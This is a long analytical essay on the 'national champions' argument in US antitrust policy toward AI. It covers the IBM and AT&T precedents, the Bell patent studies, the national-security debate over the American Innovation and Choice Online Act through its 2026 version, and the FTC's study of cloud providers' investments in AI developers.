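# Anti-monopoly advocates and the "national champions" argument in AI

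## The national champions argument and the anti-monopoly reply

A national champion is a large domestic firm that a government favours or shields from competition because officials think it strengthens the country abroad. The government may subsidise the firm, impose tariffs on its foreign rivals or use diplomacy to help it export. In the United States, the dispute is mostly about whether the government should apply antitrust law less strictly to the largest technology companies while they compete with China in artificial intelligence (AI). Antitrust law prohibits monopolisation, collusion and mergers that harm competition.

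US tech companies have made the national champions argument for years. When the Senate questioned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, a photographer captured his notes. His planned answer to the question of a break-up was that US tech companies are a "key asset" (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, made similar points in 2019 interviews, and the Open Markets Institute published an early rebuttal to them, *Why Monopolies Abroad Don't Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019). A group of former national security officials took the argument to Congress in 2021. Anti-monopoly advocates are the scholars, officials and groups who want stronger use of antitrust law and market regulation against dominant firms. They reply that competition produced the American lead and that protecting the leading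 companies would lose it.

### The case for protecting large firms

*America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sets out the case in full. Congress subsidised semiconductor production through the CHIPS and Science Act, but ITIF regards that as a one-time measure because the national debt leaves little room for more. Chinese firms have state funding. American firms will therefore have to pay for their own research, and the largest ones pay for a great deal of it. In 2021 the world's top corporate spenders on research and development were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and China's Huawei. The five American firms together outspent the top 81 Chinese-owned firms. ITIF concedes that start-ups matter too, but argues that many lack the scale and reserves to survive predatory competition from China.

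Laskai and Foster (2024), who study how antitrust relates to national security, argue that big companies often have scale and global influence that a government can use to achieve its foreign policy goals.

ITIF also cites historical cases. In the 1950s RCA was the world's largest consumer electronics firm. The Justice Department made it give away its patents, and by ITIF's account the main beneficiaries were Japanese manufacturers. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, had to license the transistor cheaply to companies including Siemens and Ericsson. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, its research arm, Bell Labs, declined and foreign companies came to dominate telecoms equipment. A long antitrust lawsuit made IBM timid. ITIF's *Antitrust Can Hurt U.S. Competitiveness* adds Xerox, which had to license its photocopier patents under a 1975 settlement.

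The spending figures are large, but they measure what firms put in and don't show whether the total would fall if, say, Amazon's cloud business and online shop were separate companies with separate revenues. The patent cases are a more serious problem for the anti-monopoly side, because foreigners as well as Americans can use a free licence.

### The anti-monopoly reply

From 2021 to January 2025, Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Tim Wu is a law professor at Columbia University. He went to the White House in 2021 as special assistant to the president for technology competition policy, according to ProMarket's *A Conversation with Tim Wu* (2023). The Open Markets Institute is a non-profit in Washington and Brussels that campaigns against concentrated private power.

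Khan made the anti-monopoly reply in a speech at the Carnegie Endowment on 13 March 2024 and returned to the subject in a 2025 essay. According to *FTC Chair Khan*, the law firm Mintz's account of the event, she called monopoly power a major threat to American interests and leadership, and concluded, "We need to choose competition over national champions." That conclusion combines several claims, and a reader can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

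In one reply to the national champions argument, Khan said that monopolies may deliver marginal improvements, but that the innovations that change a field have historically come from "the disruptive outsider". If so, a country that protects its current leading companies will improve the technology it already has but is less likely to produce breakthroughs.

Another argument is that a firm already earning most of the profit in a market has less incentive to innovate, because a better product would mostly replace its own sales, whereas a newcomer's would take sales from other firms. Economists associate this point with Kenneth Arrow, and the opposite view, that monopolists innovate more because they can afford to, with Joseph Schumpeter. In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, the legal scholar Sitaraman (2020) gives the example of Bell Labs, which developed recording devices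 in the 1930s that could have served as answering machines. AT&T's management suppressed them because it feared people would use the telephone less.

Anti-monopoly advocates also argue that concentration makes supply fragile. Khan said that in a concentrated system, one shock can cause shortages of anything from baby formula to IV bags. Sitaraman quotes Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, making the same point about the chip designer Qualcomm. Chertoff's concern is that a single national supplier concentrates vulnerability in one place. This argument is strongest where there is only one supplier, so it is weaker for AI models, which several American companies make, than for some of the chips and cloud services they depend on.

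The last claim is that a company's interests may differ from its country's. Sitaraman listed what the big American firms were doing in China as of January 2020. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing and had proposed a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple had moved its Chinese users' cloud data to China. Facebook was absent only because Chinese officials kept blocking it. He argued that companies with so much at stake in China are poor advisers on China policy, and that a few large ones give Beijing more leverage than many small ones would. He considered whether monopoly profits might free a firm from needing the Chinese market, but rejected the idea because the firms were plainly trying to enter it. That rejection relies on how the firms behaved in one period. His examples also point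 to a problem with doing business in China more than with size, since a small company can depend on Chinese customers too.

Wu's contribution is mainly economic. In a 2018 essay against what he called Facebook's "China argument", which Sitaraman summarises, he wrote that "fierce competition at home yields stronger industries overall", and contrasted Japan's support for its electronics companies with American antitrust action against IBM. He has since developed the comparison at length. His draft working paper, *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, treats antitrust as a way for a government to strengthen an industry, and describes two ways it does this. First, firms that cannot collude or merge have to improve or lose customers. Second, when one firm controls a bottleneck that other businesses depend on, such as a telephone network or an operating system, antitrust law can stop it from stifling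 businesses in adjacent markets.

A government can do all this without being hostile to the industry. Wu points out that the federal government bought IBM's computers and funded computing research while the Justice Department was trying to break IBM up. He compares the industry to an athlete who needs both food and sparring partners.

### What the advocates want for AI

The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) turned the general argument into a programme. The institute was responding, on 15 March 2025, to the Trump administration's request for views on a federal AI Action Plan. It objected to the plan's framing, which it believed equated innovation with protecting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. It wrote that three of those companies held two-thirds of the world cloud market and that Nvidia held 90%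 of the market for the graphics chips used for AI.

Open Markets asked the FTC and the Justice Department to examine partnerships between large companies and AI start-ups, as well as outright mergers, and to block them where necessary. It said enforcers should be ready to make companies that have abused their dominance sell businesses that create a conflict of interest, especially cloud computing. The institute also wanted the government to regulate the cloud as a public utility, with fair and non-discriminatory access and prices, so that the owners of computing power could not use it to favour their own AI services.

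The other demands on the list go beyond antitrust law. The government would build public computing capacity for start-ups and researchers, invest in open-source AI, and stop a few large firms from capturing federal contracts. AI companies would have to obtain consent before training on copyrighted work. This last demand is justified separately by fairness to writers and publishers, but it is in some tension with the others because a rich company can pay for licences more easily than a new one can.

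### IBM, AT&T and the protected firms abroad

Both sides rely on the same American cases. Khan said that the United States sued IBM and AT&T while Japan and Europe sheltered their own champions. She said the decision to sue led to the personal computer and a revolution in telecommunications, while the sheltered firms "fell behind and are long forgotten".

In Wu's account, the Justice Department brought its monopolisation case against IBM in 1969. That year IBM began to sell software separately from its machines, after its general counsel warned that bundling them was a glaring violation of antitrust law. Within about a decade software had become one of the fastest-growing industries in the country. When IBM entered the market for personal computers, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft without demanding exclusivity from either, so other companies could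 build compatible machines. IBM also considered buying Microsoft while Microsoft was small, but its lawyers advised against it. The government dropped the case in January 1982 without having won it, so any good the suit did came from making IBM cautious. Wu admits that IBM may instead have been too stupid to see what its own computer was worth.

The government went further with AT&T. A 1956 settlement kept the company out of computing, and regulators later limited its involvement in data processing and online services. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Wu argues that these measures made room for the first online services and, eventually, the American internet companies.

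Japan backed Fujitsu and NEC, and Britain backed ICL. Wu writes that both countries generally protected these firms from competition at home. The two countries got, at best, plausible rivals to IBM, and very little independent software industry. Japan and Germany left their telephone monopolies freer to expand, and fewer new industries grew up around them. This part of the comparison is thin, though, because it fills only a few paragraphs of Wu's draft and the three countries differed in many ways besides antitrust policy. "Long forgotten" is also too strong, since Fujitsu and NEC are still in business.

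The Microsoft case shows how hard it is to settle such disputes by dates. Wu credits the case with protecting young web companies from Microsoft. ITIF answers that by the end of 2004, the year the settlement received final approval, Google had gone public and Facebook already existed. But Microsoft was under pressure well before then, as an appeals court had ruled on its conduct in 2001. The threat of a remedy can change a company's behaviour years before the remedy does, but it leaves much less evidence.

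### Boeing and the car makers

Wu uses aircraft and cars as American examples of sparing a champion. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and became the only American maker of large airliners. The merger was presumptively illegal under the standards of the time, but the White House and the Defense Department favoured it and the FTC let it through. The FTC's chairman denied that the agency was creating a national champion. When the European Commission objected, the White House threatened trade sanctions. Twenty years later, the Commerce Department imposed duties of nearly 300% on Bombardier, a Canadian company trying to enter the market for larger jets, and Bombardier gave up.

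Boeing survived as one of the world's two major sellers of airliners, but regulators grounded its 737 MAX, and no American company has emerged to challenge Boeing. Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues more generally in ProMarket's *Antitrust and Industrial Policy Symposium* that protecting a champion often backfires on both the company and the state.

The other major seller, however, is Airbus, which France, Germany, Spain and Britain created with public support. It took a large part of a market that American firms had led, and it is the clearest counterexample to the claim that Europe's champions failed. Wu accepts that without American help, Boeing might have lost the world market to a subsidised rival. But he argues that this would justify aiding Boeing, not letting it absorb its last domestic competitor.

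Government lawyers drafted a 104-page complaint to split Chevrolet from General Motors but never filed it. American carmakers neglected small cars until Japanese companies had taken that market. The American companies' share of US car and truck sales fell from 94% in 1961 to less than half in 2008, even though the Reagan administration had negotiated limits on Japanese exports.

Wu sets the growth of the four industries side by side, using figures from a study by the economist Dale Jorgenson and co-authors.

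| Industry | US antitrust policy | Growth per year, 1960–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and software | Repeated major suits | about 20–35% |
| Telecoms and IT services | Repeated suits, then a break-up | about 6–8% |
| Cars | No suit against the core business | 2.4% |
| Aerospace | Little enforcement | 1.2% |
| Whole economy | | 3.45% |

The pattern fits Wu's argument, but there are only four cases, and technology is an obvious rival explanation. Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper, while the physics of flight limited improvements in aeroplanes. Wu accepts that technology and antitrust both played a part. He also observes that antitrust cases tend to concentrate on industries with high growth and profits, so growth may have attracted the lawsuits. But part of the difference in treatment came from a legal threshold, not from how promising cars were. General Motors had about 55%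 of its market, short of the 70% or so that courts usually want in a monopoly case.

### Measuring the effect on innovation

Better evidence comes from the 1956 AT&T settlement, which required the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) to license 7,820 patents free of charge, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) tested whether other inventors then built more on Bell's work by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that matched them in publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949, when the government filed its suit. The two groups gained citations at the same pace until 1954, but Bell's patents gained them faster from 1955, when companies could see the settlement coming.

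Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than they would have without the settlement. The increase was 32% among young, small firms and individual inventors, and about 6% among the rest. As a check, the researchers looked at four companies that the free licences did not affect, including RCA and General Electric, and found that they did not cite Bell more. Bell built somewhat less on its own patents, but this drop was much smaller than the gain elsewhere.

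All of the increase came from outside telecommunications equipment, a finding that Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) kept in the published version. Bell still owned both the factory that made telephones and the local companies that bought them, so a rival that could use a patent for free had almost nobody to sell to.

Bell stayed whole because of a national champions argument. The Justice Department had wanted to separate the factory from the telephone companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against this, and the secretary of defense wrote that separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Pentagon prevailed, and the researchers found no gain in innovation in the industry where it had shielded Bell.

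*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) studies the 1984 break-up by comparing fields of technology in which Bell had been active with similar fields in which it had not. Patents by US inventors rose by 19% in Bell's fields after the break-up (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a statistical estimate for an intact Bell, based on the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. That shortfall equals about 24% of the Bell System's yearly average between 1970 and 1981. But the successors filed more heavily cited patents, which does not fit ITIF's account of the break-up ruining a great laboratory.

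The study also qualifies Khan's account, because most of the outsiders had experience with technology, though not in Bell's market. About 63% of the increase came from companies that already held patents, and only 37% from companies with no patenting record.

Foreign companies gained less than American ones from the 1956 case. After 1984, foreign inventors also took out more US patents in Bell's fields, though some of these may have covered technology that Ericsson, Nokia and others already sold at home. ITIF is therefore right that opening a domestic market lets foreign firms in. But patent counts can't test its complaint about equipment sales, because a country can invent more and still lose the factories. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since ITIF looks at what happened to the firm the government sued and Wu looks at the industries that grew up around it.

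### What carries over to AI

The obvious difference between AI and these earlier industries is cost. After 1956 a small company could use the transistor patents for free, and a software firm of the 1970s needed little besides programmers. Training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. Open Markets itself cited an estimate that the leading AI corporations would invest about $1 trillion over five years. Wu writes that an antitrust remedy can fail by destroying necessary scale, and gives the example of two steel companies that can compete abroad only if they merge. Sitaraman replies that today's giants would still be very large after a break-up and that public research money could fill any gap, but ITIF's argument assumes that this money will not be available.

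Whether scale would be lost depends on the remedy. Both Bell studies are about a company that used its control of one layer of an industry to keep rivals out of another. The closest parallel in AI is a cloud provider that rents computing power to AI developers while competing with them or owning part of them, a relationship the FTC later studied. Separating those businesses, or requiring equal access to the cloud, need not make any developer smaller. The Bell studies offer almost no evidence about splitting one AI developer into several, each with a fraction of the computing budget.

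Regulators set Bell's prices to allow it a fixed rate of return, and Watzinger and colleagues think this is the likely reason it cut its research so little after 1956. Meta and Google have no such guarantee, so their research spending might fall more sharply if their profits fell.

The strength of the anti-monopoly reply also depends on how long the contest with China will last. IBM's separation of software from hardware took about ten years to produce a large industry, so someone who expects the contest to be decided within two or three years can accept all of Wu's history and still want to postpone the lawsuits. Someone who expects a long contest has more reason to worry that American AI companies will decline as Detroit's carmakers did.

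The failure of free licences in the telephone business may be the most useful precedent for current policy. Access to Bell's inventions did little for companies that could not reach Bell's customers. Open Markets wants the government to support open-source AI, which could face the same obstacle if a few cloud companies control the computers developers need to train and run it.

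## The China argument against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) is a bill to stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products and excluding rivals. Members of Congress have introduced versions of it since 2021, but none has passed. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022) describes the 16-month House investigation of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple that preceded the bill. The bill would regulate how these companies treat other businesses but would not break up any of the four.

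### What the bill would forbid

The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022), in the version the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate that March, would make ten kinds of conduct illegal. For three of them, a regulator would have to prove material harm to competition: favouring the platform's own products, limiting a rival's ability to compete on the platform, and enforcing the terms of service unequally. For the other seven, the company would have to prove that it had done no such harm or had a good reason. These include denying rivals technical features that the platform's own products use, using a seller's private data to compete with that seller, and ranking the company's own services by rules that are not neutral. Fines could reach 15% of a company's US revenue.

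To be covered by the 2022 bill, a platform had to have at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States. It also had to have either a billion monthly users worldwide or an owner with US sales or a stock market value above $550 billion. Its operator had to be a "critical trading partner", meaning that it could cut businesses off from their customers or from tools they needed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill could cover the main platforms of Meta, Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as well as TikTok.

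Suppose someone searches Google for a hotel in Denver. Google shows its own map and hotel listings at the top, above a travel site that would have ranked higher if Google had applied the same rules to both. A regulator could sue under the ranking provision. Google would then have to prove that the placement did not materially harm competition, or that it was necessary for search to work properly and no less discriminatory design would work. Google could keep its map at the top if the map ranked first under the same rules Google applies to other sites.

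The bill also covers operating systems and digital assistants, so Apple and Google might have to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to a phone's features that Siri and Gemini have.

A company could defend its conduct as a security measure, but it would have to show that the measure was narrowly tailored, reasonably necessary and not a pretext.

### The officials' letters and the replies

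On 15 September 2021, before the Senate bill existed, twelve former national security officials wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House about a package of House antitrust bills. They included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. As Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* reported, they argued that China supports national champions, and that breaking up American companies while leaving Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba alone could damage the innovation that America's lead depends on. They asked Congress to study the security implications before going further.

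The House package included the House version of AICOA and a separate bill to make platforms split off some of their businesses. The officials' warning about break-ups applies much more to that separate bill than to AICOA. Axios also noted that the officials left out China's crackdown on its own technology companies, including a reported plan to break up the payments app Alipay.

Several signatories had joined the boards of organisations that received money from technology companies or worked for them. Politico found that all twelve had some tie to the companies, according to The Hill's *Big Tech allies point to China, Russia threat in push to squash*. Those ties are a good reason to check the officials' claims, but they don't show them to be false.

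The American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four other groups replied on 12 October. They used much of their letter to make the same arguments about divided loyalties and concentrated risk as other anti-monopoly advocates. They added that the United States can never beat China on size, because a Chinese monopoly starts with more than a billion customers and a state that can direct its research.

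The groups also claimed that TikTok would not exist if Facebook had not killed Vine, an American video app, and left a gap. But Twitter owned Vine and closed it, so Facebook's conduct was at most one cause of its closure.

EFF, a digital rights group, compared the officials' letter to AT&T's defence 40 years earlier, when the company's lobbyists persuaded the Defense Department that a monopoly network was essential to national security. The lawsuit against AT&T went ahead anyway and led to the company's break-up in 1984.

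Senators introduced their version of AICOA on 18 October 2021. The Washington Times (2022) reported that in January 2022 Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, wrote that legislation before Congress would "break" the company's search, maps and email services and give foreign companies an edge. Google also warned that American companies might need officials' permission to launch new features. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16 to 6 on 20 January.

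In February, ITIF answered the anti-monopoly groups in its *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy Regarding National Security*, arguing that small firms are no more likely than large ones to put national security first, since every company that wants Chinese customers has to please Beijing. Its examples were Marriott and Delta, which apologised after the Chinese government took down their websites in 2018. Both are large companies, so the examples show that the problem extends beyond technology but not that it is unrelated to size.

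ITIF also argued on economic grounds that more competition pushes close rivals to innovate to get ahead, but can discourage innovation when one firm leads and the others follow, because it reduces the profits of becoming the leader. ITIF suggested that American industries may be closer to the second case, but gave no measurements to support this.

Seven former officials, three of whom had signed the first letter, sent a second one on 18 April 2022. Russia had by then invaded Ukraine, and the emphasis moved from innovation to cyberattacks and disinformation. The officials said that equal access for business users would be "an open door for foreign adversaries", and they wanted the armed services, intelligence and homeland security committees to review the bills. The industry group TechNet published the letter in *Bipartisan group of National Security leaders call on Congressional Armed Services,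 Intelligence*. A note disclosed that one signatory, Jeh Johnson, was a partner in a law firm whose clients included technology companies with an interest in the legislation.

The full Senate never voted on the bill. GovInfo's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, an index to the 2022 Congressional Record, lists speeches and the committee's report but no floor vote. According to The Hill, many senators who had supported the bill in committee said they would probably oppose it on the floor without major changes. Some of them feared that it would help America's adversaries. California's two senators objected to a bill aimed at companies in their state. Amazon and Meta each spent more than $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021, and two lobbyists said the industry planned to delay the bill until the midterm elections. The China argument was part of this opposition, but there is no good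 evidence that it decided the outcome.

### The security claims and the bill's text

The officials' concern about foreign access had some basis in the original bill of October 2021. A Chinese company that sold through an American platform would have had the same rights as any other business user. It could have asked for the data that its own sales and customers generated, and for the technical features that the platform's competing products used, but not for the platform's trade secrets or other intellectual property.

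The Judiciary Committee's amendments dealt with much of this. They excluded any business that the Chinese government controlled or that was a clear national security risk. Platforms would not have to share data or connect their systems with companies on US sanctions or security lists. The amendments also ruled out any reading of the main prohibitions that would probably send data to the Chinese government. The committee had published this text almost seven weeks before the April letter. The officials were writing about the House and Senate bills together, but their warning of "unfettered access" was already out of date for the Senate bill.

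Under the amendments, a private Chinese company could still qualify if the government owned less than a quarter of it and did not substantially control it in some other way. The 2023 version, which GovInfo reproduces, also excluded companies organised under Chinese law, but that might not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country.

The complaint that the bill spared Chinese platforms was also fair at first. The original size test used only US sales and stock market value, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was not listed on a stock exchange. The amendments added the test of a billion users worldwide, which probably brought TikTok within the bill.

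The bill's text gives less support to Google's warning about needing permission, because no company would have to ask before launching a product. The government would have to sue in federal court afterwards to challenge it.

The claim about security tools is harder to dismiss. Google's *How Congress' anti-tech bill undermines security* said the legislation would compromise the company's ability to keep users secure by default. Supporters replied that a platform could still block dangerous apps if it applied the same rule to its own. That would cover most ordinary screening, but some protections depend on giving the platform's own software access that outsiders do not have. A company that restricted access this way would have to be ready to justify it in court. With up to 15% of its US revenue at stake, it might sometimes open a feature that would have been safer to keep closed.

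### Conservatives against the national security argument

The officials faced opposition from the right as well as the left. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejected their case in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022). Ellis and Frederick argued that Google, Apple and Amazon are not national champions in the Chinese sense, because Chinese companies receive subsidies and cheap capital and take direction from the Communist Party, while the American government has no comparable control over its companies. They cited Google's refusal in 2018 to continue Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract.

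This shows that Washington can't count on a large firm to do what it wants. But ITIF favors large firms because of their research spending, which doesn't depend on Washington's control over them.

Ellis and Frederick expected the more useful military innovation to come from newer companies that build autonomous systems, such as Anduril and Shield AI. As evidence of divided loyalties, they also pointed out that more than 90% of Facebook's monthly users were outside the United States and Canada. But that figure also weakens the anti-monopoly groups' claim that America cannot compete on size, since American companies can have customers abroad.

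They noted that opponents of AICOA were ignoring its exclusions for foreign adversaries, though they accepted that courts and regulators would need to refine those exclusions. The report disclosed that Ellis was also general counsel of Rumble, a video company that was suing Google. His interest deserves the same treatment as the former officials' ties.

But Republicans were divided. Robert O'Brien and John Ratcliffe, who held senior security posts under President Trump, made the China argument in a letter to Republican leaders, according to Fox Business' *Former Trump advisers warn Big Tech breakups could make the US vulnerable*.

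### The 2026 bill

The Judiciary Committee did not take up the 2023 version. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) on 10 June 2026. It went to the same committee, which Grassley now chairs. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill's supporters include the Open Markets Institute, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the software company Replit, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*. The sponsors say the bill gives officials no power to dictate how companies develop AI.

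The sponsors' released version of the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* differs from earlier versions in several ways that matter to the security argument.

| | October 2021 | March 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | $550bn in US sales or market value | The same for listed companies, $30bn in earnings for others; or 1bn monthly users worldwide | Owner's revenue averages at least $175bn a year |
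| US reach | 50m monthly users or 100,000 business users | The same | 34% of people over 12, or 34% of households as subscribers |
| "Critical trading partner" test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese companies as business users | Included | Excluded if the government controls them | Also excluded if organised under Chinese law |
| Proof needed for the security defence | More likely than not | More likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence, with records from the time |
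| Maximum fine, as share of US revenue | 15% | 15% | 10% |

The bill is now stricter about which Chinese companies can benefit, but it also makes the security defence harder to use. A platform that reacted quickly to a threat might have had a good reason but no suitable record of it. The bill also drops the test of a billion worldwide users, so TikTok or another Chinese platform would be covered only if its owner met the revenue threshold. On these two points, the security objection is stronger against the 2026 bill than against the amended 2022 bill.

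Slover (2026), writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, supported the bill but told its sponsors that the revisions needed a fresh review to make sure they were clear and workable.

Opponents now talk more about Europe than about China. ITIF's *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), a letter signed by more than 30 groups and individuals, compares the bill to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts similar conduct by large platforms. The signatories warn that the bill would help "state-backed rivals abroad" but do not name China. They also argue that it would weaken American diplomacy, because Washington has been pressing other governments not to adopt such rules. That is a real drawback for anyone who wants the European law changed, whether or not the bill helps China.

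The signatories also object that the bill could cover a company that lacks market power. Dropping the "critical trading partner" test strengthens this objection, because that test came closest of anything in the earlier bill to measuring power over other businesses.

The European evidence is mixed in quality. The letter cites a survey in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays tied to regulation. The survey concerned AI regulation in general, and ACT, the trade group behind it, signed the letter. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) offers more direct support. It quotes Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute complaining that companies delayed AI tools in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act. But a delayed launch in Europe does not show that the company's research slowed.

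*The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, argues that AI has made the bill unnecessary. It reports that US venture capital investment passed $412 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of the money going to AI companies founded since 2015, and says that a five-year-old entrant overtook the market leader among business customers within three years. These are good signs of competition between AI developers, but they don't show that a new developer can reach customers through Apple's phones or Google's search results on equal terms, which is what AICOA is about. ITIF's 2022 reasoning also implies that more competition should encourage innovation when companies are already competing this closely.

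Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, worries instead that the bill would give the Trump administration's enforcers sweeping new power, according to MLex's *US Big Tech bill turns content moderation disputes into antitrust enforcement* (2026).

### National security in the Google search case

ITIF and its co-signatories also say that existing antitrust law is sufficient, and point to the government's victories over Google. Google itself made the national security argument in one of those cases. After Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share search data with competitors. In March 2025 a Google spokesman said these proposals would harm national security as well as consumers and the economy. As the hearing on remedies began in April, the company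 argued that the proposals would hold back American innovation during a race with China.

The Justice Department kept its demand for the sale of Chrome under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But in March 2025 it dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, because the sale might have unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead for advance notice of new investments. It dealt with the security risk of data sharing by limiting recipients to competitors that met security standards and posed no risk to national security.

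Mehta kept that restriction in his September 2025 ruling. He ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app. He refused to order the sale of Chrome, reasoning that Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restraints.

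## The FTC's study of cloud companies' deals with AI developers

The Justice Department initially wanted Google to sell AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The FTC had already spent a year studying that investment and two similar ones, Amazon's in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In each case, a cloud provider had invested billions of dollars in an AI developer that needed to rent a great deal of computing power.

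### Why the FTC ordered the study

By the end of 2023 the press had reported the rough size of the investments and that the developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' clouds in return, but most of the contract terms were still secret. All three cloud providers also make their own AI models, so each had invested in a customer that was also a competitor. According to the FTC's later account, Khan said when the study began in January 2024 that it would show whether such deals "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition".

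The FTC conducted the study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order a company to answer written questions about its business, management and relations with other companies, even if it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. The FTC can publish what it learns as long as it protects trade secrets and confidential figures. A 6(b) study can't by itself block a deal or change a contract. An earlier 6(b) study, published in 2021, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had completed 616 deals in about a decade without having to notify the government. Companies must give notice of many large mergers, but an investment combined with a cloud contract may give the investor much of what a takeover would.

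The FTC asked the five companies for their agreements, their reasons for making them, and information about how much influence each had over its partner. It also asked for internal analyses of the effect on competition and for documents about exclusivity.

The FTC published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report by its technology staff, on 17 January 2025, in Khan's last days as chair. Staff put Microsoft's publicly reported investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion, and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

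### What the contracts contained

Staff had to conceal most names and figures, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. A reader can't tell whether such a term was typical or which companies had agreed to it.

All three cloud providers received a large financial interest in their partners and some right to share revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights, according to press reports. Some of the companies' documents described a full takeover of the developer as possible, while others contained less enthusiasm for the idea.

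The cloud providers' influence over their AI partners varied. At least one had a right to advance notice of its partner's important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards.

At least one developer also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as the ones it sold directly. It could not release new models to its own customers first or reserve better versions for them. Such a term protects the cloud provider's sales of AI models by removing a reason for customers to buy directly from the developer.

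### Circular spending

The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds, which FTC staff called circular spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $8 billion on the provider's cloud over four years. If supplying that computing costs the provider $5 billion, it makes $3 billion on the service, so it has spent a net $7 billion on shares that would have cost an ordinary investor $10 billion. If the developer fails after the four years, the provider has lost $7 billion instead of $10 billion, and has also recorded $8 billion in cloud sales.

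The discount depends on the provider having spare computers. If it could have rented the same machines to other customers for $8 billion, it gains nothing from the developer's business, and the shares cost it the full $10 billion. Computing was scarce in 2023 and 2024, so the providers may have saved less than the circular payments suggest. A long contract still reduces the provider's risk. One provider wrote internally that even if its partner ran out of money, it would recover what it had spent on equipment and could resell the capacity or use it itself.

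In the same example, the developer gets $2 billion to spend freely and $8 billion of computing that it probably needed anyway, but it loses the chance to spend the $8 billion at a cheaper cloud provider.

The cloud spending commitments were large compared with the investments. Anthropic had reportedly agreed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, which was more than Google had invested, and $4 billion on Amazon's over five years. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one company said publicly that different teams had negotiated the two. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

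### Shared technology and information

Some developers received discounts much larger than cloud providers advertised, though FTC staff didn't know what other big customers had negotiated in private. Microsoft had also built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and said in 2020 that it was among the five largest publicly known.

In return, the cloud providers learned how leading AI developers work. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a participant described these employees as the main way of transferring technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another relied on its partnership until its own model could compete. The developers helped improve the providers' AI chips, and their plans showed what computing they would need years ahead. One provider called this information a "multi-year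 crystal ball".

### The areas staff said to watch

One concern was access to computing power and talent. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer might have a reason to withhold scarce computing power from that developer's competitors. Staff did not find that any provider had done this, but they found signs of a shortage. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing power for short periods and could not sign long contracts. Another complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding capacity. The contracts might also hurt smaller cloud companies by committing the biggest buyers to other providers. On talent, staff pointed to deals in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the heads of the AI start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept.

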